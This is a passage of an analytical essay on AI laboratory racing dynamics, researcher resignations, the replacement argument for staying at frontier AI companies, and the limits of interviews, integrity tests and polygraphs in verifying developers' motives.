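The five laboratories in the example don't mind which of them acts, but in a race they would. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much difference this makes. Each of *n* teams has a random level of ability between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

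A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe and successful AI no better than a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* times *e* to it. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen one time in *n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or take complete precautions if that value is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero with complete precautions.

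The number *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. At *µ* = 1, the difference between the least and most able possible teams matters as much as the difference between taking every precaution and taking none. The table gives the chance of disaster for five teams at *µ* = 1, using this formula and the corresponding ones for teams that know more.

| Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
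|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

Motives matter in the model through enmity, and lower enmity makes the race safer in every column. The zero in the bottom row depends on no team knowing its own ability, and it rises to 50% with ten teams instead of five. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for real laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects.

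A company that wants the profits for itself will have high enmity (*e*), but so will a team of idealists who are sure that their rivals would misuse AGI. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned" rival that came close to AGI, which amounted to a promise of low enmity towards only the rivals it judged to fit that description. A laboratory that picks people for devotion to its mission could end up with staff who care more about strangers but also feel more enmity towards rivals.

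One team also can't reduce the risk much by lowering its own enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could differ in enmity but don't work out a case. Suppose, under the same rules, that four of the five teams have *e* = 1, the fifth has *e* = 0, and nobody knows anyone's ability. The fifth team minds losing only because the winner would probably cause a disaster. It would almost never win if it took complete precautions, so it cuts its safety to about 0.40. The others settle at about 0.23, and the fifth team still wins only 8% of the time. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 76%.

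### Pressure on careful people

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) make a general version of this argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They think discussions of AI risk concentrate too much on the last step before the harm, when somebody misuses a system or a system malfunctions. That focus leads to remedies such as ethical guidelines, more careful engineers and punishment for the guilty. They would also take a "structural" view and ask how competition and other incentives push decision-makers, even "well-intentioned and competent ones", into risky choices. They argue that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if one person behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

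Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

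This example supports the structural view less clearly than Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest. An engineer who cared enough about people in the road might have refused to switch off the brake. The company might then have given the job to someone else, but that is a guess. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that "structural" sounds as though no person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people who call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents still blame Boeing. Competitive pressure can explain the engineers' choice without excusing it. It is more useful for a regulator to ask whether the next group of engineers would do the same. If the pressure stays, many probably would.

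OpenAI has complained of the same pressure. In a statement by Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, it said that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). In September, for example, it said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at "a real competitive cost". It wants shared standards so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind the others. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) reports that the company made a similar request a year earlier, calling for shared safety principles and "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics".

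Altman also described his motives in a post the same day, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. He said that he loved technology and its acceleration, but added, "I love people more." Even if he is sincere, caring about people doesn't give him information about what precautions another company is currently taking.

OpenAI isn't neutral here, because a company that has slowed down would like its rivals to slow down too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that TechCrunch linked the September pause to a series of security incidents, so OpenAI may have had less choice than its statement implies. The same report says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any such incidents. At least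 two competitors have therefore slowed down without a shared standard. Competition evidently leaves companies some freedom, though six weeks is a short time and neither company has stopped competing.

OpenAI has also begun to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help laboratories agree on how to measure progress. In the race model, publishing these figures moves the teams from the table's middle column towards the right-hand one, which helps if enmity is low and makes no difference at *e* = 1. Where ability matters more than it does in the table, publication can make the race slightly more dangerous. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories, InfoCom reports. Perplexity figures also give information only about ability, whereas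 OpenAI says it lacks information about other companies' precautions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that people often have to change their behaviour together. This requires an agreed definition of the problem, agreed limits, a way to check who respects them and a credible punishment for those who don't. OpenAI's statement proposes limits but leaves open who would enforce them.

### Mistakes that idealists are prone to

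Good motives can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it. Any concern Helen has for strangers is a reason not to take a shortcut, whereas Martin takes one because of his concern for them. If he expects AGI to save 3 million lives a year, he can believe that cutting 11 days from the containment test will save about 90,000. That is a far greater temptation than Helen's $20,000 bonus, and he can give in to it without feeling guilty.

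Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, gave a reason to distrust such calculations in a 2008 post, *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for their own benefit. Someone with this kind of mind, which he calls "corrupted hardware", doesn't feel dishonest, because it seems obvious to her that everyone would be better off if she were in charge. His remedy is a rule that, for the good of the tribe, people shouldn't cheat to seize power, even when doing so seems to benefit the tribe. For Martin, the equivalent would be that nobody may shorten a containment test to save lives, even when this would save lives. Yudkowsky still thinks that consequences are what matter in the end, but he expects people with biased judgement to get better consequences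 if they refuse to make certain calculations.

His evolutionary story is plausible, but the post gives little evidence for it. The remedy also depends on which way people are biased. Yudkowsky himself imagines creatures that would need the opposite rule, because they overestimate the harm they do to others and would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. An anxious safety tester who sees a catastrophe in every odd result might be a little like them. But a person who stands to gain fame, money or power from going ahead is more likely to have the bias Yudkowsky describes.

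Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, raises similar doubts in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* about the kind of team the Singularity Institute hoped to recruit. He worries that it could do harm even if it only investigated whether safe AGI was feasible. Its members might overrate their own abilities, carry on because they had already put in years of work, or become too attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If most of them eventually decided to give up, those who disagreed could leave and start their own AGI teams, taking the dangerous knowledge with them. This would be the unilateralist's curse inside a single organisation, and very altruistic members might be especially likely to leave because they would think the fate of the world was at stake.

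A follow-up post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, gives another reason to doubt that such a team would often be right. The team's design would depend on answers to many philosophical problems, and past attempts at such problems suggest that the team would be very unlikely to get them all right.

Readers of Wei Dai's first post suggested several checks against self-deception. The organisation could have testers whose only job is to find faults, as one group writing software for NASA did, or it could ask one team to prove a design feasible and another to disprove it. One reader pointed out that publishers can use two proofreaders to estimate how many errors remain in a book. If the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, and 12 of these are the same, about 2 more have probably escaped both. Another reader objected, citing research on software, that separate teams' mistakes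 aren't independent. If so, both proofreaders would tend to miss the same errors, and the estimate would be too low. Wei Dai replied that all these checks multiply the cost of a careful project and slow it down relative to competing projects that don't care about safety.

Arguments about bias apply to both supporters and critics of AGI research, but people can easily use them against only one side. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* says that critics of Friendly AI projects, including its own author, can't be trusted either. People who want to stop AGI can also enjoy status and become attached to a cause. If someone on either side has a reason to deceive herself, that is a good reason to check her work, but it doesn't show that she is wrong.

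### From conviction to fanaticism

Fanaticism is an extreme form of idealism. David Althaus and his co-authors define it in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* as the combination of absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. They count it as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. They stress that they aren't historians and that many of their classifications are debatable.

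Even if the counts are right, they show only how many atrocities involved fanatics. Before rejecting a passionate candidate, a laboratory would need to know how many people with strong moral convictions become fanatics. Althaus and his co-authors themselves warn against confusing strong conviction with fanaticism. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time but remained open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

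Fanaticism matters for AGI because a technically successful project could make it worse. An AI that did what Stalin wanted would pass many safety tests. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, had earlier suggested that some fanatics might use their AGIs "to align reality with their beliefs". Fanatics would also be the most dangerous competitors in a race. Armstrong and colleagues mention, but don't analyse, teams with *e* above 1, which hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

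Few people at AI laboratories resemble the Red Guards, but one comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that confident and apparently rational worldviews can also be dangerous when their believers see them as universal and benevolent. Its example is the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, encouraged by Western governments that spoke of freedom. The comparison with a laboratory is loose, but the description of people who are sure they are rational and benevolent fits some technology companies quite well. This problem is different from malevolence, since such people may not be cruel at all.

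### Wanting the right outcome more than the credit

Supporters of a motive condition can reply that these failures come from good motives that are incomplete. A researcher who wants the decision about the protein model to go well, and knows that five laboratories face it, has an excellent reason to wait for a vote. Waiting reduces the chance of a wrong publication from 58% to 3%. If she is right that the model should be published, she loses little by waiting, because a majority would approve a project with a true value of +1 about 97% of the time. A selfish researcher who would gain from publishing has no such reason, and would have to be threatened with a penalty before she would wait. Similarly, a team with no enmity towards its rivals loses nothing it cares about when it joins a safe rival that is ahead.

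This reply seems right, and it explains why Bostrom and colleagues address their principle to people who act out of concern for the common good. But compassion is not enough, because the researcher also has to believe that her own judgement could be the one that is wrong. People who have given up a high salary for a cause may find this harder than most.

It also appears to conflict with the best argument for requiring ethical motives, that a conscientious engineer would keep objecting after the head of safety told her to ship. "Comply in action, defy in thought" leaves her more room to object than it may seem to. She can put her objection in writing, ask for the harsher check and insist that someone more senior decides. But she must not secretly damage the model, even if she is sure that she knows best.

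A researcher has less reason to defer to others when they all want to ship. Bostrom and colleagues accept that existing institutions can be biased. Five managers whose bonuses depend on the same launch share a bias, so their vote is little better evidence than one manager's opinion. Martin Luther King Jr., who went to jail for breaking laws he thought unjust, would have failed a test of obedience, and a laboratory that selected for obedience would lose the people most likely to object. It would do better to look for people who argue hard, accept a fair decision against them, and can tell a fair decision from a rigged one. An interviewer could ask a candidate about a time when colleagues outvoted them on something they thought would cost lives, and what they did afterwards.

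## Whether conscientious people should do this work at all

A conscientious researcher can resign if her colleagues outvote her on something dangerous, but some people think she should never have taken the job. If they are right, requiring ethical motivation would select the people who should work elsewhere. The usual defence of staying is that someone less careful would replace her.

### George and the weapons laboratory

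In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting the children. An older colleague offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says no because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that he isn't keen on them either, but that the research will go on without George, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would push it along faster. That candidate's zeal worries the colleague, which is partly why he wants George to have the job.

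Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, will usually tell George to accept the job, because his children will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. Williams disagreed, and he also thought the question was harder than this answer makes it seem. For a consequentialist, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, whereas Williams thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments central to his life. If he has to set it aside whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best results, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams saw as an attack on his integrity.

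One reply is that integrity can be self-indulgent. If George refuses and the other chemist finishes a nerve agent two years sooner, its victims will have suffered so that George could keep his conscience clean. An appeal to integrity also can't show which commitments deserve respect, since fanatics have commitments too. Both points are fair, but Williams didn't claim that commitments always outweigh consequences. In a companion example, captors will kill twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will live. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot.

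Some consequentialists have tried to make room for integrity. Peter Railton argued in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) that people may do more good over a lifetime if they have firm commitments than if they calculate the consequences of every choice, even though the commitments will sometimes lead them to a worse action. The world may be safer if some chemists would never make weapons. This defends George's character better than it defends his decision, which could still be one of the cases where a commitment leads to a worse action.

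Unlike an engineer at a frontier AI laboratory, George would do good by working slowly. The laboratory would soon notice if she trained its models slowly on purpose. To keep her job, she has to help build what she fears, and do good by being more careful than someone else in her position would be.

### What her replacement would do

The replacement argument is that a person's effect in a job is the difference between what she does and what her replacement would do. If a tester finds ten serious faults a year and the next candidate would have found eight, her effect is two faults a year. A complete account would also include what each would do without the job, since the tester might do valuable work at a university and the candidate might join a rival laboratory.

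Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, of whom 30 are careful. If 15 of the careful ones resign in protest and the laboratory replaces them from a pool in which 10% are careful, on average 1.5 of the recruits will be careful. The laboratory then has 16 or 17 careful researchers instead of 30. In general, if *r* careful people leave and a share *q* of their replacements is careful, the laboratory loses *r*(1 − *q*) careful people.

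| | Researchers | Careful | Not careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody resigns | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 15 resign, 10% of replacements careful | 100 | 16.5 | 83.5 |
| 15 resign, 30% of replacements careful | 100 | 19.5 | 80.5 |
| 15 resign, nobody replaces them | 85 | 15 | 70 |

The effect on safety could be larger or smaller than the fall in the number of careful researchers. Suppose two researchers picked at random check each risky decision. If 10% of the replacements are careful, the chance that neither checker is careful rises from about 49% to about 70%. But if the laboratory can't fill the posts, it gains no careless people and has 15% fewer people to build with. The effect therefore depends largely on how easily the laboratory can recruit.

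The 10% is invented, though a low figure is plausible. International Business Times' *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* describes a report that Amodei has privately worried about new recruits who come to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. This account is second-hand, and his complaint was about a lack of devotion to the company, which isn't the same as a lack of care. If a campaign to keep conscientious people out of AI laboratories worked, it would lower the figure further.

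The replacement may be an AI agent rather than a person. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours at the company for every hour an employee worked, counting only the agents that staff use interactively. The company has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. A protest by junior engineers might therefore slow the work less than it would have a few years ago. However, Wilmers and colleagues also find that human attention now limits what the agents can produce, which would make each person who reads the agents' work carefully harder to replace.

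The argument suits some jobs better than others. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi recounts that David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026. Whoever has that job decides how frankly to describe a model's faults, so a less careful successor could do real damage. The argument is weaker for an engineer who makes models more capable. If she is easy to replace, her leaving won't slow the company, but her staying won't make it much safer either, unless she is unusually careful. If she is too gifted to replace, she can't excuse her work by saying it would happen anyway.

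### Resignations that do more than open a vacancy

Resigning can also inform the public, which may make up for the lost care if it changes policy. Suppose the laboratory has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with 30 careful researchers and a 12% chance with 16.5. The 15 resignations reduce the overall risk only if they have more than a one-in-three chance of producing a law that halves it. A single resignation takes away much less care, so if the risk rises in proportion, it needs only a 2.6% chance of producing the same law, though even that is a lot to expect from one engineer's letter.

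Most such letters reach few people. Lichtenberg (2026) compares three resignation letters in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, reached about 1 million in February 2026. Jacob Coxon, a much less senior researcher who left Anthropic that September, passed 100 million within days. Coxon had never posted on the site before, according to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*. With numbers this unequal, resignations could achieve a good deal on average even if the typical one achieves almost nothing. But a researcher thinking of resigning can't know how widely her own letter will spread.

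Politicians responded quickly to Coxon. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, says that within three days more than 70 British parliamentarians had urged the prime minister to adopt a ban. Miotti runs ControlAI, the campaign group behind a bill to ban superintelligence, and so has an interest in showing momentum. An MP introduced the bill on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, so Coxon can't have caused it, though he probably brought it supporters.

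Lichtenberg thinks the timing mattered more than the argument, because the American public had already turned against AI data centres. He also mentions the "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's audience is therefore good evidence that a resignation can get attention, but not that he was right about the danger.

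The toy example also assumes that careful people who stay remain careful. Sharma wrote in his farewell letter that he had repeatedly seen, "within myself" as well as in the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. If each careful person, old or new, has a 10% chance every year of ceasing to be careful, the 13.5 careful researchers that the laboratory keeps by avoiding the protest fall to about 8 after five years. This weakens the case for staying, but it would reverse the case only if those who changed did more harm than their replacements would, perhaps because outsiders still trusted them.

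### Rotblat and the physicists who stayed

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. As he explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up. He no longer had a reason to stay, so he asked to leave and returned to Britain. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. They therefore did not learn his reason when he resigned, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later. He had more influence afterwards, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and campaigned publicly, proposing an oath for young scientists.

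Rotblat gave several reasons why other physicists stayed. Many were simply curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan and that they could argue about controlling it later. A few feared for their careers. He believed that most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Some who stayed objected. In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. Its members could make an informed argument because they were still on the project, but the government bombed Hiroshima anyway. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said decades later in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he couldn't understand why he hadn't left when Germany was defeated, though people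 there hadn't been considering it.

Neither leaving nor objecting changed what happened in 1945. The comparison also can't settle whether an AI researcher should leave, because secrecy stopped Rotblat from doing what Coxon did. The difference between Rotblat and Wilson is more useful. Rotblat had joined for a reason that could cease to apply, and he noticed when it did. Someone who builds AGI only because a worse developer might build it first is in a similar position, and ought to know what news about that developer would make her stop.

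### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Coxon resigned at 27 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he wrote in his resignation posts that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that many at OpenAI didn't understand what was at stake, while people at Anthropic did but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves.

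According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the researcher at first meant only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore." Later he decided that resigning could itself be useful. He started with a reason like George's and then found a consequentialist one. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before he would have received his shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to.

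Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and were still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he said that current models were no extinction threat and that the company was trying its best. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

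All three men could be acting sensibly on the same beliefs. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his leaving probably slowed Anthropic's progress, if it had any effect. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, where a worse replacement could do harm. Critics would answer that safety staff also make a dangerous company look respectable and its products easier to sell. This is a real drawback of staying, though it is hard to measure, and it is smaller if the staff say in public that their employer has no plan.

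Their agreement also weakens the idea that people must leave to inform the public. Coxon had claimed that people inside the laboratories privately feared extinction, and readers had more reason to believe him once two of those people said so under their own names. Hubinger had already explained why he was happy with the alignment of current models but very worried about later ones in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), which he adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. Employees who can publish such worries without losing their jobs have less need to resign, but a company can withdraw that permission at any time.

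### Can someone with good motives build AGI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. If they are right, a careful laboratory would cause the same disaster as a careless one, so it would hardly matter if one replaced the other. They want governments to stop the work everywhere. It would follow that nobody with good motives who understood the danger would now build AGI, since good motives would be useful only for helping to stop it.

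Well-meaning people could still build dangerous AGI by mistake. Yudkowsky seems to allow for this. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he wrote that many researchers feared a catastrophe but thought others would carry on if they quit, and he asked the rest of humanity to help them out of this trap. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, is less forgiving. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she told Shapira in the interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company. Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he went there to help design the character of its model Claude.

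Anthropic's reason for building AI is a version of the replacement argument. In its constitution for Claude, the company calls its strategy a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. The company has also hoped to make its rivals compete on safety, which Amodei calls a race to the top.

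George would fill a post that already exists, but a new company can add a competitor to the field. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, OpenAI carried on and the field gained another company. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, replacing one of five hostile teams with an unselfish one cut the chance of disaster from 80% to about 76%. With only the four remaining hostile teams, it would have been 75%. So the unselfish team lowers the risk if a hostile team would otherwise have taken its place, but raises it slightly if the place would have stayed empty. The model leaves out any influence the newcomer has on its rivals' standards, which is a large part of what Anthropic claims to offer.

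Anthropic has some evidence of its influence. When Amodei wrote in September that companies should slow the development of more capable models, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, Common Dreams reports. It is less certain whether the company would accept second place. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sets out Amodei's list of sacrifices the company has made for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to firms based in China. Nathan Calvin, a critic, had offered his own list, which included Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place." The lists can both be accurate, because a company that wants to be careful and also to stay ahead will make some sacrifices for safety but probably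 won't give up its lead.

Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, gives an insider's explanation in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He joined in October 2024 and left about three months before he wrote it. He believes that Anthropic selects for altruism and that Amodei sincerely cares about the world. But he thinks that people who trust their own company more than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and therefore a reason to go on thinking badly of the rivals. If OpenAI turned out to be reasonably responsible, much of the excuse for racing against it would disappear. Zarkesh says he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. His account isn't proof, since people who have left also have a reason to think that leaving was right. But Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and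 China.

Anthropic's case rests on the claims that somebody worse would otherwise take its place and that a careful developer has a much better chance of avoiding disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares deny the claim about careful developers, and nobody can test it safely. Outsiders can at least check the claim about rivals by comparing what the companies do.

### A condition that nobody could meet, or that insiders would meet too easily

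If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody who understood the danger could meet a condition of ethical motivation. An application to work on AGI would be evidence that the applicant was either selfish or mistaken. A government that believed this should ban the work, which would be clearer and wouldn't require officials to judge anyone's motives.

On Anthropic's view, many people could meet the condition, and most of them would already work at Anthropic. They would also be the obvious people to advise on the test. Passing it would give them official support for the belief, which Zarkesh came to distrust, that they are the good ones and so ought to stay in front. The condition is meant to restrain developers, but their company could use the result to justify carrying on and to argue against any rule that would make it lose its lead.

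A condition that really worked would remove careful researchers' main reason for staying. If the law could ensure that every replacement at every laboratory was careful, *q* would be 100%, and the 15 careful researchers could resign without making their laboratory any less careful. George could turn down the job without worrying, because the law would also stop the zealous chemist from taking it.

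## How far a researcher's values can be verified

A law could guarantee careful recruits only if somebody could tell them from people who merely claim to be careful. Psychologists have no standard test of whether a researcher's concern for strangers is strong enough to change what she does. They have spent decades on related questions, such as whether a person is lying or will steal from an employer. Their results probably overstate how well a test of motives would work, because a lie or a theft is an event, and investigators can sometimes establish whether it happened.

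### Listening to candidates

The simplest method is to ask candidates why they want the job and watch for signs of lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truthful statements for lies.

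An interviewer's suspicion is therefore very weak evidence. If one candidate in five is lying about her motives, an average interviewer will suspect about 41% of all candidates, and 23% of those suspected will be lying, compared with 20% of all candidates. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, so a sincere candidate may look less honest because she badly wants to work on safety.

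Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later search for people who are unusually good at spotting lies, whom a laboratory might hope to use as interviewers. The best individual score was about 75%, but when many people guess, a few will score that well by luck. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

Experiments on lying usually contain as many lies as truths, which isn't true of most workplaces. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data to take account of this and of people's tendency to believe each other. If only 1% of candidates lied, the average judge's accuracy would rise to about 61%, only because she would hear more truths. An interviewer who believed everybody would be right 99% of the time but would never catch a liar.

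Interviewers do better when they ask about past behaviour. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared ways of predicting job performance. Structured interviews predicted it best, with an average correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This is encouraging for interviewers who ask, for example, how a candidate behaved when colleagues outvoted her. But the interviews predicted overall job performance, and a manager who has promised a model to a customer may think an engineer who holds it back on ethical grounds is doing her job badly.

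### Integrity tests

Some employers give applicants an integrity test, a questionnaire designed to predict theft, absence and other misconduct. Overt tests include direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty and sometimes about past thefts. Personality-based tests measure traits such as dependability, and their purpose is disguised.

*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) combined 665 correlations, based on 576,464 data points, for a personnel security research centre of the American military. A journal published the work in 1993 as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*. Applicants' test scores had an average correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' later ratings of their performance. The correlation with misconduct was 0.58 when misconduct was measured by people's own admissions, but 0.32 when it was measured by outside evidence such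 as company records. In the studies most like real hiring, which tested applicants and then followed them, overt tests had a correlation of 0.39 with misconduct in general but only 0.13 with theft alone.

Twenty years later, *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 104 studies that met stricter rules and found a correlation of only 0.15 between test scores and job performance. The correlation with misconduct was 0.32 overall, 0.42 when employees reported on themselves and 0.15 when the evidence came from employers' records. Companies that publish the tests had also found a higher correlation with job performance than other researchers had (0.27 against 0.12).

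If test scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 means that someone who scores in the better half on the test has about a 55% chance of being in the better half for conduct. The chance rises to about 60% with a correlation of 0.32 and 63% with 0.41.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the new review used only part of the available data. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the older review met their inclusion criteria. More recently, Sackett and colleagues put the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.31, and their figures imply that it is below 0.05 in about a tenth of workplaces. The test publishers'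 better results are a reason to lean towards the lower estimates. But company records miss thieves who weren't caught, so the correlation of 0.15 between test scores and recorded misconduct is probably too low.

Even the highest estimates provide little evidence about concern for strangers. Ones and colleagues believe that the personality-based tests mostly measure conscientiousness, which to psychologists means being dependable, careful and responsible. Helen, who works for the money and never skips a check, would do very well on them. The tests did seem to predict misconduct better in complex jobs, with a correlation of 0.68, which would make them more useful to AI laboratories. But this figure came from only 2,246 people, and Ones and colleagues call their explanation for it speculation.

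### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies of whether examiners can detect lies from these records. It concluded that examiners do much better than chance, though far from perfectly, when they ask about a particular event and the person has not been trained to beat the test.

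Security screening is harder because the questions are vaguer. An honest employee asked whether she ever revealed classified information may wonder whether some old conversation counts. A question about motives would be vaguer still. If an examiner asks engineers whether they care about the people their work may affect, a scrupulous engineer who doubts that she cares enough may react more strongly than a complacent one.

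The National Research Council committee calculated what would happen if examiners tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. That assumption was generous, because the median in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86 and the committee thought laboratory studies overestimate accuracy.

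| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

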